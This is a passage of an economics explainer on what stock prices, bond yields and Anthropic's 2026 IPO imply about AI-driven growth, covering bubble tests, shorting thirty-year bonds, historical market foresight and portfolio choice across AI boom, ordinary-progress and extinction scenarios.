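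| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26%, and most of it comes from the assumed jumps. Wachter and Wachter call the last scenario a "singularity", but it falls well short of explosive growth, which at 30% a year would multiply output by more than six in seven years.

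It also falls short of what some AI developers describe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. The AI sector would have to grow 22-fold after 2027 to produce that much, which would take three more jumps.

Wachter and Wachter derive their estimate of long-run growth, about 7% a year, from share prices. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026. They assume that investors require a real return of about 8%, which is the 2.7% yield on thirty-year TIPS plus an equity premium of five percentage points. The Gordon formula then implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth on average in the AI sector, and in the whole economy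 once AI dominated it.

This figure is doubtful for three reasons. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share even if total dividends don't grow. If net buybacks were worth 2% of the market's value each year, the implied growth in total payments would fall from 7% to 5%. The calculation also treats the whole index as if it were the AI sector. Finally, in early 2000, when the dividend yield was also a little over 1% and long-term TIPS yielded about 4%, the same calculation would have implied growth of about 8% a year for ever, but growth since then has been far lower.

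### High growth with modest interest rates

Wachter and Wachter argue that investors could hope for growth of 7% while real interest rates are only about 3% because the growth is very uncertain. With risk aversion of 3 and σ = 1, they find that AI raises the safe rate by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three percentage points.

These two figures describe an economy in which AI already produces everything. Each year brings a 4% chance that consumption nearly doubles, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to average growth. If that extra growth were certain, the Ramsey rule would raise the safe rate by 3.7 points as well. But in 24 years out of 25 there is no jump, and cautious people save with those years in mind. The formulas for rare events from earlier give:

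change in safe rate ≈ 0.04 × (1.94^−2 − 1.94^−3) ≈ 0.5 points

change in equity premium ≈ 0.04 × 0.94 × (1 − 1.94^−3) ≈ 3.2 points

The premium rises more because shares pay most after a jump, when people least need the money. Together, the two changes raise the required return on shares by about as much as growth rises. The price-dividend ratio therefore stays at about 50, the same as in the case with no risk and σ = 1.

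The effects are smaller while AI is a smaller part of the economy. If its share stayed at the level in the last table, the safe rate would rise by 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points and the premium by no more than 0.6. Treasury yields might rise even less, because faster growth would make government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the increase.

Modest bond yields are therefore compatible with expectations of rapid growth. But the same result weakens the 7% estimate, which assumed an equity premium of five percentage points. Share prices imply growth faster than 7% if AI has raised the premium above that level, and slower growth if investors accept a lower premium.

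### Are the companies right to invest?

At best, the 2.7-fold jump shows what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong, like the companies that laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They say the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data."

Competition could also cause too much investment even if every manager is right about the technology. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve 40% of the market, they will have built twice what the market needs. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company is thus betting on a large gain, but that gain could come from taking rivals' customers instead of from better technology.

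The implied jump of 2.7 does not depend much on the uncertain spending figure for 2027. If spending that year matched the 2026 forecast, the implied jump would be 2.4, and if it fell to the 2025 level, the jump would be 2.0. Most of the money is already spent or committed, though that doesn't mean the companies spent it well.

News from early December 2026 gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on its agreements to supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. Shares in Oracle, whose spending implies the most optimism of the five, fell to their lowest level in more than three years.

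Wachter and Wachter compare the boom to American railways. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railway companies later abandoned most of it, but only decades afterwards, when cars and lorries took their traffic, and income per person had nearly tripled in the meantime. The comparison is less reassuring for AI investors than it looks, because a railway that opened too early could still be used when demand grew, while AI chips lose most of their value within about four years.

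### What the S&P 500 implies

The growth that share prices imply can be estimated for the whole stock market without assuming anything about AI. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 closed at 7,297. The companies in it were on course to earn $367 per share of the index in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Expected profits were therefore about 5% of the price.

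Suppose companies pay out 60% of their profits through dividends and net buybacks, or $220. Let these payments grow at a real rate g for ten years and at 2% a year after that. If investors require a real return r, the price should satisfy:

price / payment = x + x^2 + … + x^10 + x^10 × 1.02 / (r − 0.02)

Here x is (1 + g)/(1 + r). The first ten terms are the value of the next ten years' payments, and the last term is the value of all later payments. With Wachter and Wachter's required return of 8%, g has to be 10.7%, which raises payments to 2.75 times their current level in ten years. The table shows the growth needed under other assumptions.

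| Required real return | Growth needed if companies pay out 60% | Growth needed if companies pay out 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 7% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| 8% | 10.7% | 7.8% |

Implied growth ranges from slightly above the ordinary rate to almost 11% a year. Ten-year TIPS yield about 3%, so the rows correspond to equity premiums of three, four and five percentage points. Nobody can measure the premium accurately enough to choose between them. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calculated it in five ways for 1 December 2025 and got results from 3.59% to 5.83%.

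Using such an estimate here would also be circular, because Damodaran's usual method starts with analysts' growth forecasts and solves for the return that matches the share price. Putting that return into the formula above would largely recover those forecasts.

Analysts expect profits to grow quickly in the near future. They forecast $427.70 per share in 2027, a nominal rise of 16.5%. Over the past 25 years, their year-ahead forecasts have been 5.9% too high on average, and correcting for that would reduce the rise to about 10%.

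Investors do not seem to be paying unusually high prices for profits beyond the next year. By 5 November 2026, earnings forecasts had risen 34% that year but share prices had risen only 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The S&P 500 cost 17.7 times the next year's expected profits, below its ten-year average of 19.1.

But the AI boom inflates current profits. Suppose a chip company sells $100 billion of chips that cost $40 billion to make. It reports a $60 billion profit at once, but the buyer spreads the $100 billion cost over four years. In the first year, the two companies' combined profits rise by $35 billion before anyone has paid to use the chips. The buyer then deducts $25 billion in each of the next three years. Total profits therefore look best while spending is growing quickly, and a price-earnings ratio based on them can make shares look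 cheaper than they are.

Profits can also grow faster than GDP. If payments to shareholders grew by 10.7% a year for ten years while GDP grew by 2% a year, they would more than double relative to GDP. This could happen if AI shifted income from wages to profits, or if American companies earned more abroad.

### What Anthropic's price implies

A single company's value is even less informative about the economy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan 2026) gives a lower figure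 for the same closing price, presumably because it counts fewer shares. The calculation below uses $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $104 billion, mostly because of how it accounted for convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in one quarter to about 45% in the next, according to FutureSearch. The nine-month total and these growth rates imply revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $67 billion at an annual rate.

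Suppose shareholders require a real return of 10%, receive nothing for ten years, and can then sell their shares for 25 times annual profits. The company would have to be worth $4.5 trillion in 2036 and earn about $180 billion a year. If it kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $600 billion, nine times the current rate. That requires growth of 25% a year for a decade. With a required return of 15%, which Wachter and Wachter assume for AI investments, revenue would have to grow 14-fold, or 30% a year.

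These are averages over good and bad outcomes. If investors think Anthropic has a 50% chance of surviving, they must expect it to do twice as well as the average if it survives. The filing gives some reasons for caution. Customers who pay by use, without a long-term commitment, supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, and management warned that new computing capacity could reduce profit margins.

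Even success on this scale would require little growth in the whole economy. If US GDP grows by 2% a year, it will be about $38 trillion in 2036, and a profit of $180 billion would be 0.5% of that. Suppose customers pay Anthropic $600 billion for work that would otherwise cost them $700 billion, and Anthropic spends $420 billion on computing power, electricity and labour to do it. Customers save $100 billion and Anthropic earns $180 billion, so the economy gains $280 billion if the people who used to do the work find equally productive jobs. That is about 0.7% of GDP, the same as Acemoglu's estimate for the whole decade.

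An investor could therefore accept Acemoglu's forecast and still buy Anthropic at this price. Similar prices for many AI companies at once would be harder to justify under that forecast, unless those companies took most of their profits away from existing businesses.

### Booms and crashes without irrationality

A crash in AI shares would not prove that investors had been irrational. In Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi's 2009 model of technological revolutions, investors are rational throughout, but the shares of innovative companies still tend to rise and then fall.

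At first, the new technology is used on a small scale and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it fails, its shareholders lose money but the rest of the economy is barely affected. Investors can spread their money over many assets, so they require little extra return for this risk. As good news about the technology's productivity arrives, they expect higher profits and the shares rise.

Good news also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once it does, a disappointment would make everyone poorer just as the shares lost value, so investors require a higher return and pay less for the shares.

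An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A share will pay $150 if the technology succeeds and $50 if it fails, with equal odds. While the technology is a small part of the economy, an extra dollar is worth the same in both cases, so the share costs $100. After the economy adopts it, success would raise everyone's consumption by 20% and failure would lower it by 10%. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth $0.48 after success and $1.52 after failure. The share's price falls to $74, although its expected payment has not changed, and the price of a safe bond hardly changes.

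Pástor and Veronesi found patterns that fit the model in American railway shares before 1861 and in internet shares around 2000. They argued that investors could not have predicted the falls in share prices. Looking back, people remember the technologies that succeeded, whose shares had risen on good news before the risk spread to the whole economy.

In Wachter and Wachter's results, the equity premium similarly rises much more when AI dominates the economy than when it is small. The stock market of 2026 also partly fits this pattern. By 21 October, expected profits had risen 31% since the start of the year while the price-earnings ratio had fallen 13.5%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). But higher real interest rates alone could explain the fall in the ratio. If shares pay out 3% of their price each year, a lasting one-percentage-point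 rise in the required return lowers their price by a quarter, unless expected growth rises too.

### Tests for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payments cannot justify. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of ways to detect one in AI shares, Wang and Chen (2026) write the price as the sum of two parts:

price = fundamental value + bubble

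People will hold an overpriced asset only if they expect to sell it for more. If they require a return of 8% and think there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst, the bubble has to grow by 35% each year it survives, since 1.08/0.8 = 1.35. Researchers therefore use statistical tests to look for periods when prices grow at an accelerating, "explosive" rate.

Such tests can show that a price rose explosively, but profits can rise explosively too. To tell a bubble from a rise justified by profits, one has to estimate fundamental value, which raises the same problem as the reverse valuation. With a required return of 8%, a payout of 60% and growth of only 2%, the S&P 500 would be worth about 3,700. Almost half of its price on 4 December would then reflect either faster expected growth or a bubble. With a required return of 5% instead, the index would be worth about 7,500, slightly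 more than its price.

Wang and Chen propose, but have not yet run, tests that combine several kinds of evidence, including price patterns, investor sentiment and the time AI equipment takes to pay for itself. Based on evidence up to May 2026, they judge that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They are most worried about private AI developers with very high valuations, start-ups with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the large suppliers of AI infrastructure have more support, citing Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, $75.2 billion of it from data centres.

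Nvidia's revenue is real, but it isn't independent evidence that AI will pay off, because much of it comes from the same companies whose spending Wachter and Wachter studied. If those companies have overestimated demand for AI, they will eventually buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's profits will fall.

Wang and Chen also cite a 2019 study by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not reliably lead to low average returns. The industries that keep rising make up for those that crash. A high risk of a crash in AI shares would therefore not prove they are overpriced.

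A crash would still slow the economy. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Companies would probably cut AI investment at the same time, which accounted for about a fifth of US economic growth in the year to the end of 2025.

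## Could the market be wrong, and could anyone profit if it were?

Many AI developers expect their technology to transform the economy soon, but few investors who were sure of this would accept a real yield of about 3% on a thirty-year bond. In January 2023, when that yield was only 1.6%, Chow and colleagues wrote that either investors were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or they were wrong and people who knew better could profit. Their model gave a thirty-year rate of 5.9% using Cotra's forecasts of AI progress, and 2.8% assuming no chance of transformative AI.

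Chow and colleagues leaned towards the first answer because of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. If so, nobody should expect to beat the market consistently. A price may still turn out far too high or too low, but nobody can tell in advance which it will be.

A third answer is that bond yields are a poor measure of what investors expect from AI. Maresca advises caution about this use of yields in a 2026 abstract posted on Marginal Revolution, because AI both speeds up growth and lowers the safe interest rate in the paper's model. The underlying problem, which the economist Eugene Fama identified in 1970, is that nobody can test whether prices are right without a theory of what the right prices would be. A yield that looks too low under the Ramsey rule may therefore reflect an error in the rule rather than in the market's pricing.

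Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%, but that growth of 30% would certainly push rates up a lot. Maresca's model is a reason to doubt that such a rise is certain, although growth in the model reaches only 11%.

### Would investors know?

The best reason to trust bond prices is the amount of money at stake. In 2023 private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt, which would lose about 4% of its value for each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-point rise would cost these investors about $2 trillion, about half of it on bonds with more than ten years to maturity. The arguments about AI were public, so any trader who found them convincing could have sold bonds before the others did.

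One reader of the post replied that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about, and doubted that trading firms had considered transformative AI. Another pointed out that many people at Jane Street, a large trading firm, read LessWrong. But a third said the firm doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. Defenders of Chow and colleagues answered that ignoring such a profitable question would be a surprising mistake. The idea that traders hadn't considered transformative AI was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, when banks publish estimates of AI's effect on bond yields and Federal Reserve officials argue about it in speeches.

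Secrecy is a more lasting problem, because the efficient market hypothesis in its usual form covers only public information. Employees of AI companies may know what unreleased models can do, but few of them have enough money to move the Treasury market. Investors also have no experience of transformative AI. Traders who repeatedly misjudge inflation lose money and eventually their jobs, which leaves more money with those who judge it well, but traders have not yet been tested this way on forecasts of explosive growth.

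### Shorting a thirty-year bond

Investors who think yields are too low can short a long-term bond. They borrow the bond, sell it, and later buy it back to return to its owner. For example, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100, in today's money, in thirty years sells for $47.67 at a yield of 2.5%. If the yield then jumps to 5%, the short seller can buy the bond back for $23.14 and keep $24.53, or 51% of the sale price.

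The jump may be years away. Meanwhile, the bond gets closer to its payment date, so its price rises and becomes less sensitive to the yield. The money from the sale usually stays with the broker as security and may earn less than the bond. The table assumes that this money earns 1% a year after subtracting inflation and the fee for borrowing the bond.

| When the yield jumps to 5% | Sale money plus interest | Cost of buying the bond back | Gain or loss, relative to the sale price |
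|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $47.67 | $23.14 | +51% |
| After 5 years | $50.10 | $29.53 | +43% |
| After 10 years | $52.66 | $37.69 | +31% |
| After 20 years | $58.17 | $61.39 | −7% |

In the last row, the short seller loses money despite being right about the yield. (Switching to a new thirty-year bond every few years would keep the possible gain close to 51%, but the annual cost would continue.)

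Yields might also fall first. At 1.5% the bond would cost $63.98, so the short seller would be $16.31 behind. The broker would demand more cash to cover the loss (a margin call) and would close the position if the short seller didn't pay.

Professional traders face an additional problem, which Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, built into a model. Arbitrage here means trading that profits from wrong prices and so helps to correct them. Most of the people who do it invest other people's money, and their clients often can't judge a strategy except by its results. After a loss, the manager has:

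money left = initial money − a × loss

If a is 1, clients withdraw nothing after a loss. If a is 2, they withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost.

Suppose a manager with $100 million shorts $50 million of the bond at 2.5%, and the yield falls to 1.5%. The fund loses about $17 million. With a = 2, clients withdraw another $17 million, leaving $66 million, slightly less than the cost of buying back the bonds. The bet is now more attractive, since a rise in the yield to 5% would bring a gain of 64% instead of 51%. But the manager will probably have to reduce it, and buying back bonds pushes the yield down further. Managers who foresee this will start with a smaller bet. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that arbitrage can be least effective when prices are furthest from their correct level.

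Investors can avoid margin calls by owning fewer long-term bonds. Pension funds and insurers could do this on a large scale, but many hold these bonds to match payments they have promised decades from now, so selling would be risky. Kotok suspects that this is why the Treasury received too few offers when it tried to buy back long-term bonds in September 2026. Limits like these can explain how a mistake in bond prices might last for years, but they are not evidence that prices are wrong.

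An investor who expects extinction can profit from the short sale only if other investors change their minds first. If AI killed everyone without warning, yields might never rise. Profits would also be worth little if they arrived only after a boom had made everyone rich. Chow and colleagues therefore also suggested borrowing at long-term rates and spending the money now, for instance on AI safety research. This works even if nobody else changes their mind, but few people or charities can borrow for thirty years at close to the government's rate.

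### How the bet has done since 2023

Some people did make the bet. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written publicly about shorting thirty-year government bonds.

In January 2023, at a yield of 1.6%, a thirty-year bond like the one above would have sold for about $62. The yield on thirty-year TIPS rose to 2.31% by 21 November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2024), and to about 2.95% by late September 2026. By then the bond would have had a little over 26 years left and cost about $47. A short seller would have gained about 25% after inflation, if interest on the sale proceeds just covered inflation and fees. The gain is approximate because published yields are for bonds that, unlike this one, pay interest twice a year.

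Costs can take a large part of the gain from shorting an actual bond. The Treasury first sold one thirty-year TIPS in February 2026 at a yield of 2.473%, or about $98 per $100 of principal. When it sold more of the same bond in August, the yield was 2.973% and the price was $88.32 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). But inflation had raised the principal by 3%, so a short seller would have paid $91.02 to buy the bond back. The short seller would also have owed about $1.20 in interest. The 10% fall in price would therefore have produced a gain of only about 6%, before any interest earned on the proceeds of the short sale.

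The bet could also lose money quickly. The yield on ordinary thirty-year Treasuries fell from 5.66% on 5 October to 5.30% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Someone who had shorted an ordinary thirty-year zero-coupon bond at the October peak would have lost about 11% in seven weeks.

The profit since 2023 does not necessarily show that investors have started to believe in transformative AI, because most explanations of the rise in yields give AI a smaller role. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that monetary policy and the fight against inflation were probably responsible, although borrowing by AI companies was probably contributing. Enna attributes the rise to inflation caused by the war in Iran, along with government and corporate borrowing. Real yields have reached their highest level in more than a decade in several major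 economies, and *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links this to bond sales by governments and AI companies.

Analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US yields to AI, mostly because of higher growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They consider inflation and budget deficits more important. If the same proportion applied to the whole rise of about 1.35 percentage points since the end of 2022, AI's part would correspond to about an 8% chance of a boom in the earlier example, where the boom might begin after ten years. If AI had caused the entire rise, the chance would be about 33%.

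The economist Robin Brooks thinks even a fifth may be too much. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) argues that US data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit instead. Companies depend far less on outside funds than they did in the technology boom of the early 2000s. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) looks at early November, when AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules for data centres. If AI had been holding yields up, they should have fallen too, but they barely moved. That counts against a large role for AI, particularly since investors who sell shares often buy Treasuries, which lowers yields. But it was only one week, and later that month the ten-year real yield rose by almost 0.3 points in ten days. The event studies also count against a large role for AI, since yields fell around the release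 of new models.

### What investors foresaw in the past

Investors' record before other large events is mixed. The historian Niall Ferguson found little sign in the London prices of the great powers' bonds that investors feared a general war until the last days of July 1914, about a month after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed shut until January 1915. Someone who had shorted these bonds years earlier because they expected a war would have had only about a week to take a profit.

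Investors may have been reasonable to think war unlikely in 1914, even though it broke out, because earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans had ended without a war between the great powers. But the episode shows that bond markets can be calm a few weeks before a catastrophe.

In 2020 investors had more warning. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January, yet the S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February. It then fell by 34% in less than five weeks. Readers of the post by Chow and colleagues disagreed about whether the market had failed. One recalled a 26 January warning on the Effective Altruism Forum and a 6 February conversation with housemates about stocking up. Another found that 21 February was the first day when at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. A third wrote that only one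 participant in a mid-January forecasting tournament had thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

Share prices alone cannot show whether the market was wrong. If investors in early February 2020 had seen a 10% chance of a 34% fall, prices should have dropped by only 3.4%, which would have been easy to miss among other news. Careful amateurs seem to have recognised the danger a few weeks before the market did, and some made money by betting on a crash. They had to take their profits quickly because the S&P 500 was back at a record by August.

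Investors did much better with the hydrogen bomb. After the United States announced its tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals hardly moved. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, concluded from this that the bomb used lithium. He was right, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper. Chow and colleagues cite this as evidence that markets can reveal unpublished information.

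But the lithium buyers had an easier task than bond investors do now, because they only had to work out which of a few companies would benefit. Orders for lithium were also already under way, so suppliers and their employees may have had relevant information. Similarly, a secret advance in AI might affect the shares of chip or power companies well before it affected Treasury yields. None of the three cases involves a forecast decades ahead, which a thirty-year bond requires. Chow and colleagues list tests of such forecasts as future research.

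### Markets and forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask users about AI directly, so nobody has to infer a forecast from interest rates. The users have often studied the question and are scored on accuracy, but they don't have comparable money at stake. If a bond price is wrong, one rich investor can profit by correcting it, while a Metaculus user who knows better is only one forecaster among many. Chow and colleagues therefore give the platform's forecasts less weight than market prices. That is reasonable for questions that many investors study closely, but less convincing for transformative AI if few investors have studied it and those who have can't afford to wait.

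The two sources may also disagree less than they seem to. Metaculus users had put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% by the autumn of 2023, on the question that Andrews and Farboodi used as a check. That forecast concerns what AI will be able to do, while bond yields depend on how fast consumption will grow. Someone could accept the forecast and still buy a thirty-year bond at 3% if they thought regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of electricity would keep growth near its usual rate for a long time.

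Even a real-money prediction market would misstate the probability of explosive growth. A contract might pay $1 if such growth has begun by 2036. If the true chance is 20%, but an extra dollar would be worth half as much to people in that case as it is today, the contract should cost about ten cents, before any discount for impatience. Reading that price as a probability would give only 10%. A contract on extinction would be worth nothing however likely extinction was, because nobody could collect.

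Chow and colleagues suggest creating other assets, including bonds whose payments rise with GDP. Investors could compare the price of such a bond with that of an inflation-linked bond due on the same date. As with ordinary Treasuries and TIPS, the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance would not affect the ratio of the two prices. The ratio would estimate expected growth much more directly than a bond yield does, although it would still give extra weight to futures in which people are poorer and need the money more.

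## How should an investor choose a portfolio across AI scenarios?

An investor who thinks market prices are roughly right still has to decide how much of each asset to own. The best choice varies even among people with the same expectations about AI. For example, a translator could lose most of their income in an AI boom, while an engineer at an AI company could lose theirs if the boom never comes. The basic theory of this choice, which dates from 1969, assumes that prices move in small steps, but a more general version can handle a few very different futures.

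### The standard rule

Suppose an investor can hold a safe asset and a risky one, such as a fund of shares. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived the best proportion to put in the risky asset:

risky share = premium / (γ × variance)

The premium is the risky asset's expected return minus the safe asset's return, γ is risk aversion, and the variance is the square of the risky asset's annual volatility. With a premium of five percentage points and volatility of 20%, the investor should put 31% of their wealth in shares if γ = 4 and 63% if γ = 2.

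The rule is very sensitive to volatility. If volatility doubled to 40% and the premium stayed the same, the cautious investor's allocation to shares would fall from 31% to 8%. *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* points out that extra risk in the asset makes the best portfolio less risky overall, and in this example the portfolio's risk would halve. If AI made shares that much more volatile, the premium would probably have to rise too, so that investors would be willing to hold all the shares available.

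The investor's age does not appear in the rule. Paul Samuelson proved the same result in a companion paper, contradicting the common advice that young people should own more shares because good and bad years even out. A longer horizon makes a loss less likely but potentially larger. With a five-point premium and 20% volatility, shares have a 44% chance of doing worse than the safe asset over one year and a 21% chance over thirty. But in the worst 5% of cases, the shareholder ends up at least 26% behind after one year and at least 59% behind after thirty. The premium and the variance both grow in proportion to time, so their ratio stays the same.

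Pure time preference doesn't appear in the rule either, although it affects how much people should spend. In Merton's model, an investor with γ = 1 and no fixed end date should spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their rate of pure time preference. A 1% annual risk of extinction has the same effect as adding one percentage point to that rate, so an investor whose rate is 2% should spend about 3% of their wealth each year but keep the same proportion in shares.

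### When the horizon does matter

The result assumes that risk aversion doesn't depend on wealth, that past returns don't help predict future ones, and that the investor has no wages. Wages are the most important omission for most people. The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019) gives Merton's example of a young person whose future earnings make up 90% of their lifetime wealth, with the rest in shares. If the stock market falls by 40%, this person loses 4% of their wealth. Someone close to retirement, with the proportions reversed, loses 36%.

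If future wages were perfectly safe, they would be equivalent to owning bonds. A worker with $100,000 in savings and future wages worth $900,000 today would then apply the 31% rule to the full $1 million and want $310,000 in shares, more than three times their savings. A worker with $900,000 in savings and $100,000 in future wages would also want $310,000 in shares, or 34% of their savings. Young people should therefore hold a larger fraction of their savings in shares because they have more wages ahead of them, rather than because they have more time to invest.

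Merton describes future earnings as low-risk, but they are a risky asset if AI might take over a person's job. Young workers have the most at stake, and they might also be unable to make up for bad investments by working longer. Merton (1971) extended the original model to include wages, uncertain lifespans and the possibility of default on supposedly safe assets. When wages are risky, though, there is usually no simple formula for the best portfolio.

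Predictable returns can also justify holding more shares over a long horizon. If prices tend to recover after a fall, a long-term investor faces less risk than a bell curve with independent years would imply. Pástor and Stambaugh (2012), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, found that such recoveries do reduce long-term risk, but that other uncertainties more than cancel the benefit. The main one is that nobody knows the true average return, even with two centuries of data. For someone who buys and holds, this adds a second term to the variance:

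variance over T years = T × annual variance + T² × variance of beliefs about the average return

If volatility is 20% and beliefs about the average return have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the second term adds 1% to the variance over one year and 30% over thirty years. If AI raised the standard deviation of those beliefs to five points, the thirty-year variance would more than double.

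Pástor and Stambaugh's conclusion reverses if investors are sure that the expected premium is never negative. This assumption is reasonable for the stock market as a whole, but less so for AI shares, which people might buy as insurance despite a low expected return.

Investors who learn from experience have another reason for caution. A run of poor returns reduces both their wealth and the returns they expect in future at the same time. For an investor with relative risk aversion (γ) above 1, this matters more as the horizon lengthens.

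### Weighting the scenarios

A sudden change gives investors no time to adjust their portfolios along the way. They can instead list the possible scenarios in advance and compare what each asset would pay in them. An investor has the right amount of an asset when:

sum of [probability × value of an extra dollar × (return on the asset − return on the alternative)] = 0

This applies the pricing formula, E[M × payoff], to one person, so the value of an extra dollar depends on that person's circumstances, not the average investor's.

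In this example, an investor with γ = 1 and savings of 100 can buy a bond and an AI fund. The table shows what each unit invested in either would eventually pay.

| Scenario | Probability | Bond | AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 60% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Displacement boom | 30% | 1.2 | 3 |
| Extinction | 10% | Worthless | Worthless |

Suppose first that the investor will earn wages of 100 in either surviving scenario. If they put a fraction x of their savings in the AI fund, they will have 220 − 70x to spend after ordinary progress and 220 + 180x after a boom. With γ = 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to these amounts, so the best x satisfies:

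0.6 × 70 / (220 − 70x) = 0.3 × 180 / (220 + 180x)

The left side is the expected harm from moving a little more into the AI fund, and the right side is the expected benefit. They are equal when x is about 23%.

Now suppose that a boom would cut the investor's wages to 20, while the probabilities and returns stay the same. They would have only 140 + 180x to spend in a boom, so an extra dollar would be worth more to them then, and the best share rises to 53%.

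| Share in AI fund | Spending after ordinary progress | Spending after a boom, wages of 100 | Spending after a boom, wages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 220 | 140 |
| 23% | 204 | 262 | 182 |
| 53% | 183 | 315 | 235 |
| 100% | 150 | 400 | 320 |

The 53% has two parts. Wages that pay 100 after ordinary progress but only 20 after a boom are equivalent to holding about 97 in bonds and a short position of 32 in the AI fund. The investor therefore needs 32 in the fund to offset this short position. The other 21 is 12.7% of their total wealth of about 165, which includes the value of their wages. Someone without wages would choose the same proportion.

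An engineer at an AI company might instead see their wages double to 200 in a boom. The best share to put in the AI fund is then zero, because their job already gives them a large stake in AI.

People whose jobs are at risk benefit much more from choosing well. For an investor with safe wages, holding a 23% share instead of only bonds is worth the same as a 0.7% increase in spending. For an investor who might lose most of their wages, holding a 53% share instead of only bonds is worth about a 5% increase.

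### Changing the probabilities

The table shows the best share in the AI fund under other beliefs, for an investor who can neither borrow nor short.

| Ordinary progress | Boom | Extinction | Share if wages are safe | Share if a boom cuts wages to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 23% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 72% | 96% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 23% | 53% |
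| 60% | 40% | 0% | 52% | 79% |

In the second row, the AI fund returns 1.06 times the investment on average if people survive, less than the bond's 1.2. The investor with safe wages buys none of the fund, but the one with risky wages puts 9% into it as insurance.

The third and fifth rows have very different risks of extinction but the same best split between the two assets, because ordinary progress remains twice as likely as a boom. Extinction makes both assets worthless, so it affects how much to save but not how to divide the savings. A higher risk of extinction leaves the split unchanged only if it lowers the probabilities of the other two scenarios by the same proportion. An investor who accepted the probabilities in the last row and then decided that a quarter of booms would end in extinction would move to the third row. Their best AI share would fall from 79% to 53% if their wages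 were at risk.

A change of ten percentage points in the probability of a boom can move the best share by more than forty points. Few people could defend an estimate of that probability to within ten points, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But moderate mistakes are not very costly. An investor with safe wages who held 72% instead of 23% would lose the equivalent of 2.6% of their spending.

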